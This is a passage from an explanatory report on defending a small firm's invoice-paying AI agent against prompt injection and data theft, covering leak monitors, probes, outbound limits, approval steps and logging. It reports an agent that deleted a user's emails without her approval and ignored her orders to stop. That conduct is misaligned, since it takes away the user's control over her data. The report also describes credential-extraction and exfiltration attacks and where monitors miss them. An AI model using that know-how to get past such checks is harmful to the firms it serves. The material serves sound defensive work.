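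An attacker can extract a key one character at a time, so the third monitor estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and blocks the conversation when the total reaches ten. The researchers wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little of the secret. The monitor caught 90% of them, on average at turn nine, with no false blocks. A standard safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%. No single turn can add more than about 4.1 bits, so the monitor needs at least three turns to block a conversation. The attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached ten.

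| Monitors used on single-turn attacks | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Canary scanner alone | 30% | 0% |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three monitors | 94% | 1.8% |
| All except the activation probe | 71% | 0.8% |

The attacks in the table came from public benchmarks, and the 1.8% false alarm rate came from a test on 1,000 harmless prompts. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can still be false at that rate. If ten of an agent's 10,000 requests are attacks, the full system will catch about nine of them and raise about 180 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 will be real.

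Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. Their prototype doesn't inspect the structured requests that agents send to tools, which is where agents mostly use credentials, and they call this a "severe structural blind spot." The prototype would also miss the false invoice, because that attack leaks no secret.

### Limiting where data can go, and stopping the agent

Limiting an agent's outgoing connections can stop a theft even if no monitor notices it. If the agent can reach only the services it needs, it can't send a customer list to the attacker's server. Meta suggests letting an agent open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has written itself, so that it can't hide data in an address.

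These limits don't help when data leaves through a permitted service, as in the *Comment and Control* attacks, where coding agents published secrets on GitHub. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) addresses this by checking the content of each outgoing tool call as well as its destination. A separate model decides whether sensitive records can go to an unknown recipient, so this last check can also be wrong.

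After an attack, the firm needs logs that distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent did the work, what it tried to do and where, who approved it, and what changed. Investigators can then tell attempts that a rule blocked from those that succeeded. The firm's log should also record where each account number came from.

Switching an agent off doesn't cancel its tokens, and OpenAI warns that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The firm therefore needs to be able to stop the agent and revoke its credentials from outside the agent. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It began deleting them and ignored her messages to stop, so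 she had to run to the computer to stop it. Nobody had attacked the agent, but a hijacked one would be no more likely to obey.

### The 40-person firm with these defences

The table applies each layer to the firm's invoice agent.

| Layer | Harm it stops | What remains | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment rules | Payments to unlisted accounts or above the limit | Overcharging by a listed supplier, within the rules | New suppliers wait |
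| CaMeL-style labels | New steps in the plan, and account numbers taken from emails | False details that the policy accepts | Tasks in which an email decides what to do |
| Rule of Two | Unsupervised payments based on strangers' emails | Mistakes by the supervisor | Most overnight work, unless a reliable check replaces the person |
| Approval of new accounts | Changed bank details, if the manager checks them | A manager who approves by habit | A few minutes per change |
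| Leak monitors | Some leaks of credentials in the agent's replies | False payments, and secrets inside tool calls | Time spent on false alarms |
| Outbound limits | Data sent to unfamiliar servers | Leaks through permitted services | Research on the open web |
| Logs and revocation | Further harm after discovery | Money and data already gone | Little, apart from upkeep |

The firm doesn't need all of these. Fixed payment rules and approval of new accounts would stop the false invoice, and the agent could still pay known suppliers overnight. Outbound limits would also interfere little with the agent's work, because it doesn't need to browse the web to pay bills.

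An attacker would then have to get a false account onto the list. One way is to take over a real supplier's mailbox and announce new bank details from the usual address. The agent would pass the change to the manager, and the safety of the firm's money would depend on whether she makes the telephone call.
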